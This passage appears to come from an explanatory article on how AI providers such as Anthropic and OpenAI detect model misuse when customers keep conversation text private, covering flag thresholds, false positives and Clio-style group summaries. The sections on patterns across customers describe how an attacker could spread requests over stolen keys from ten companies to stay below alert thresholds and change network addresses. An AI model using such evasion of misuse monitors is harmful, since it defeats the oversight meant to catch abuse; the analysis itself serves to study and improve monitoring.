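Anthropic can partly answer this objection because only eligible organisations can use EFS, and Exame reports that the usage rules and real-time safeguards still apply. An established bank is probably less likely than an anonymous account holder to be a criminal enterprise, but it may have thousands of employees who could misuse a model. If a customer gave the same innocent explanation for 20 cyber alerts in a month, Anthropic would have good reason to ask questions even if it couldn't read the text.

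OpenAI can do more without the customer's cooperation, because it can base enforcement decisions on the signal itself. It hasn't published how severe or frequent signals have to be before it suspends a customer. A higher threshold would interrupt fewer innocent businesses but give an abuser more time to finish.

Other customers may ignore the alerts. As Help Net Security points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a small company may have nobody to do it. The seven-day deadline lets Anthropic see which customers fail to respond, though Abdullahi's account mentions no penalty for missing it. AWS is stricter about its own enquiries into suspected violations. If a customer doesn't respond, AWS may suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock. It sends these enquiries to the email address on the account, so a company that doesn't check that address could lose its assistant.

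### Correcting wrong flags without the text

Suppose Private Safety Processing sends OpenAI identical signals flagging ten customers for biological misuse. Nine are hospitals or drug companies asking ordinary questions about toxins, and one is a front for people trying to make a weapon. A trained reviewer who could read the text might identify the front in an afternoon. Without the text, OpenAI can only suspend all ten, leave all ten alone, or ask each for an explanation.

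Asking customers to share conversations seems best, but it may favour customers who misuse the model over legitimate ones. A hospital might not be allowed to share patients' conversations, while a front company could send a few harmless, hand-picked ones. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false positives. OpenAI has said publicly that customers can appeal and share text voluntarily.

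Classifiers are also harder to improve without readable text. Help Net Security reports that customers' text under EFS isn't used to train classifiers, so a nurse's wrongly flagged question can't become a training example. Anthropic could estimate precision from customers' responses to Safety Cases, but customers have an interest in calling their own cases harmless. It can't measure recall by sampling unflagged conversations, because its staff can't read them. It could still test the classifiers by running invented attacks through its own account.

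The customer's staff may judge some flags better than the provider's reviewers could. A bank's security team knows whether the bank hired someone to attack its network, whereas an outsider would see only a request for attack code. Anthropic says many customers wanted their own people to do the review because strict rules limit who can see their privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Review by the customer is probably the best argument for EFS after privacy, though it applies more to large regulated firms than to a retailer with one part-time security engineer.

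### Patterns across different customers

Customer-owned storage may also hide an attack spread over several companies. Suppose a thief steals one key from each of ten companies and sends four related requests with each key. If the software opens a case only after eight related requests in one customer's storage, no company gets an alert, although the thief has sent 40 requests.

Anthropic's case for retention relied on comparing text across accounts. EFS may allow this within one company, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether it can compare records from different companies. OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts but doesn't explain how its system identifies related interactions, or whether those interactions can come from different customers.

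The provider could fill part of this gap by comparing network addresses and classifier scores across customers. But the thief could change addresses, and ten sets of individually ordinary requests might all get low scores.

### Clio and summaries of groups

Providers can also look for patterns across customers by collecting summaries instead of text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that does this with conversations the company already holds. A model extracts features such as the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group that is meant to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that are too small and runs a final automated check for descriptions that could still identify someone. Analysts can browse the remaining descriptions without opening individual conversations.

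Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is a good result for measuring how people use a model, though real conversations are probably messier. The test doesn't show how much misuse Clio would miss.

Clio exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, even though the individual conversations might not have looked harmful. It also revealed classifier mistakes, such as flagging players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons and people who wanted help with their own CVs.

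Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports begun in February 2025 on the kinds of work people do with Claude. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that uses *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. Clio relies instead on the model following its privacy instructions and on the minimum group size, which do not guarantee such a limit.

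EFS could in principle produce summaries like Clio's inside each customer's storage and send only those summaries to Anthropic. Anthropic could then notice the same unusual activity at ten companies without reading their conversations. But four requests at each company would probably be too few to form a group. Lowering the minimum group size enough to include them would also produce summaries of what a handful of innocent employees had asked.
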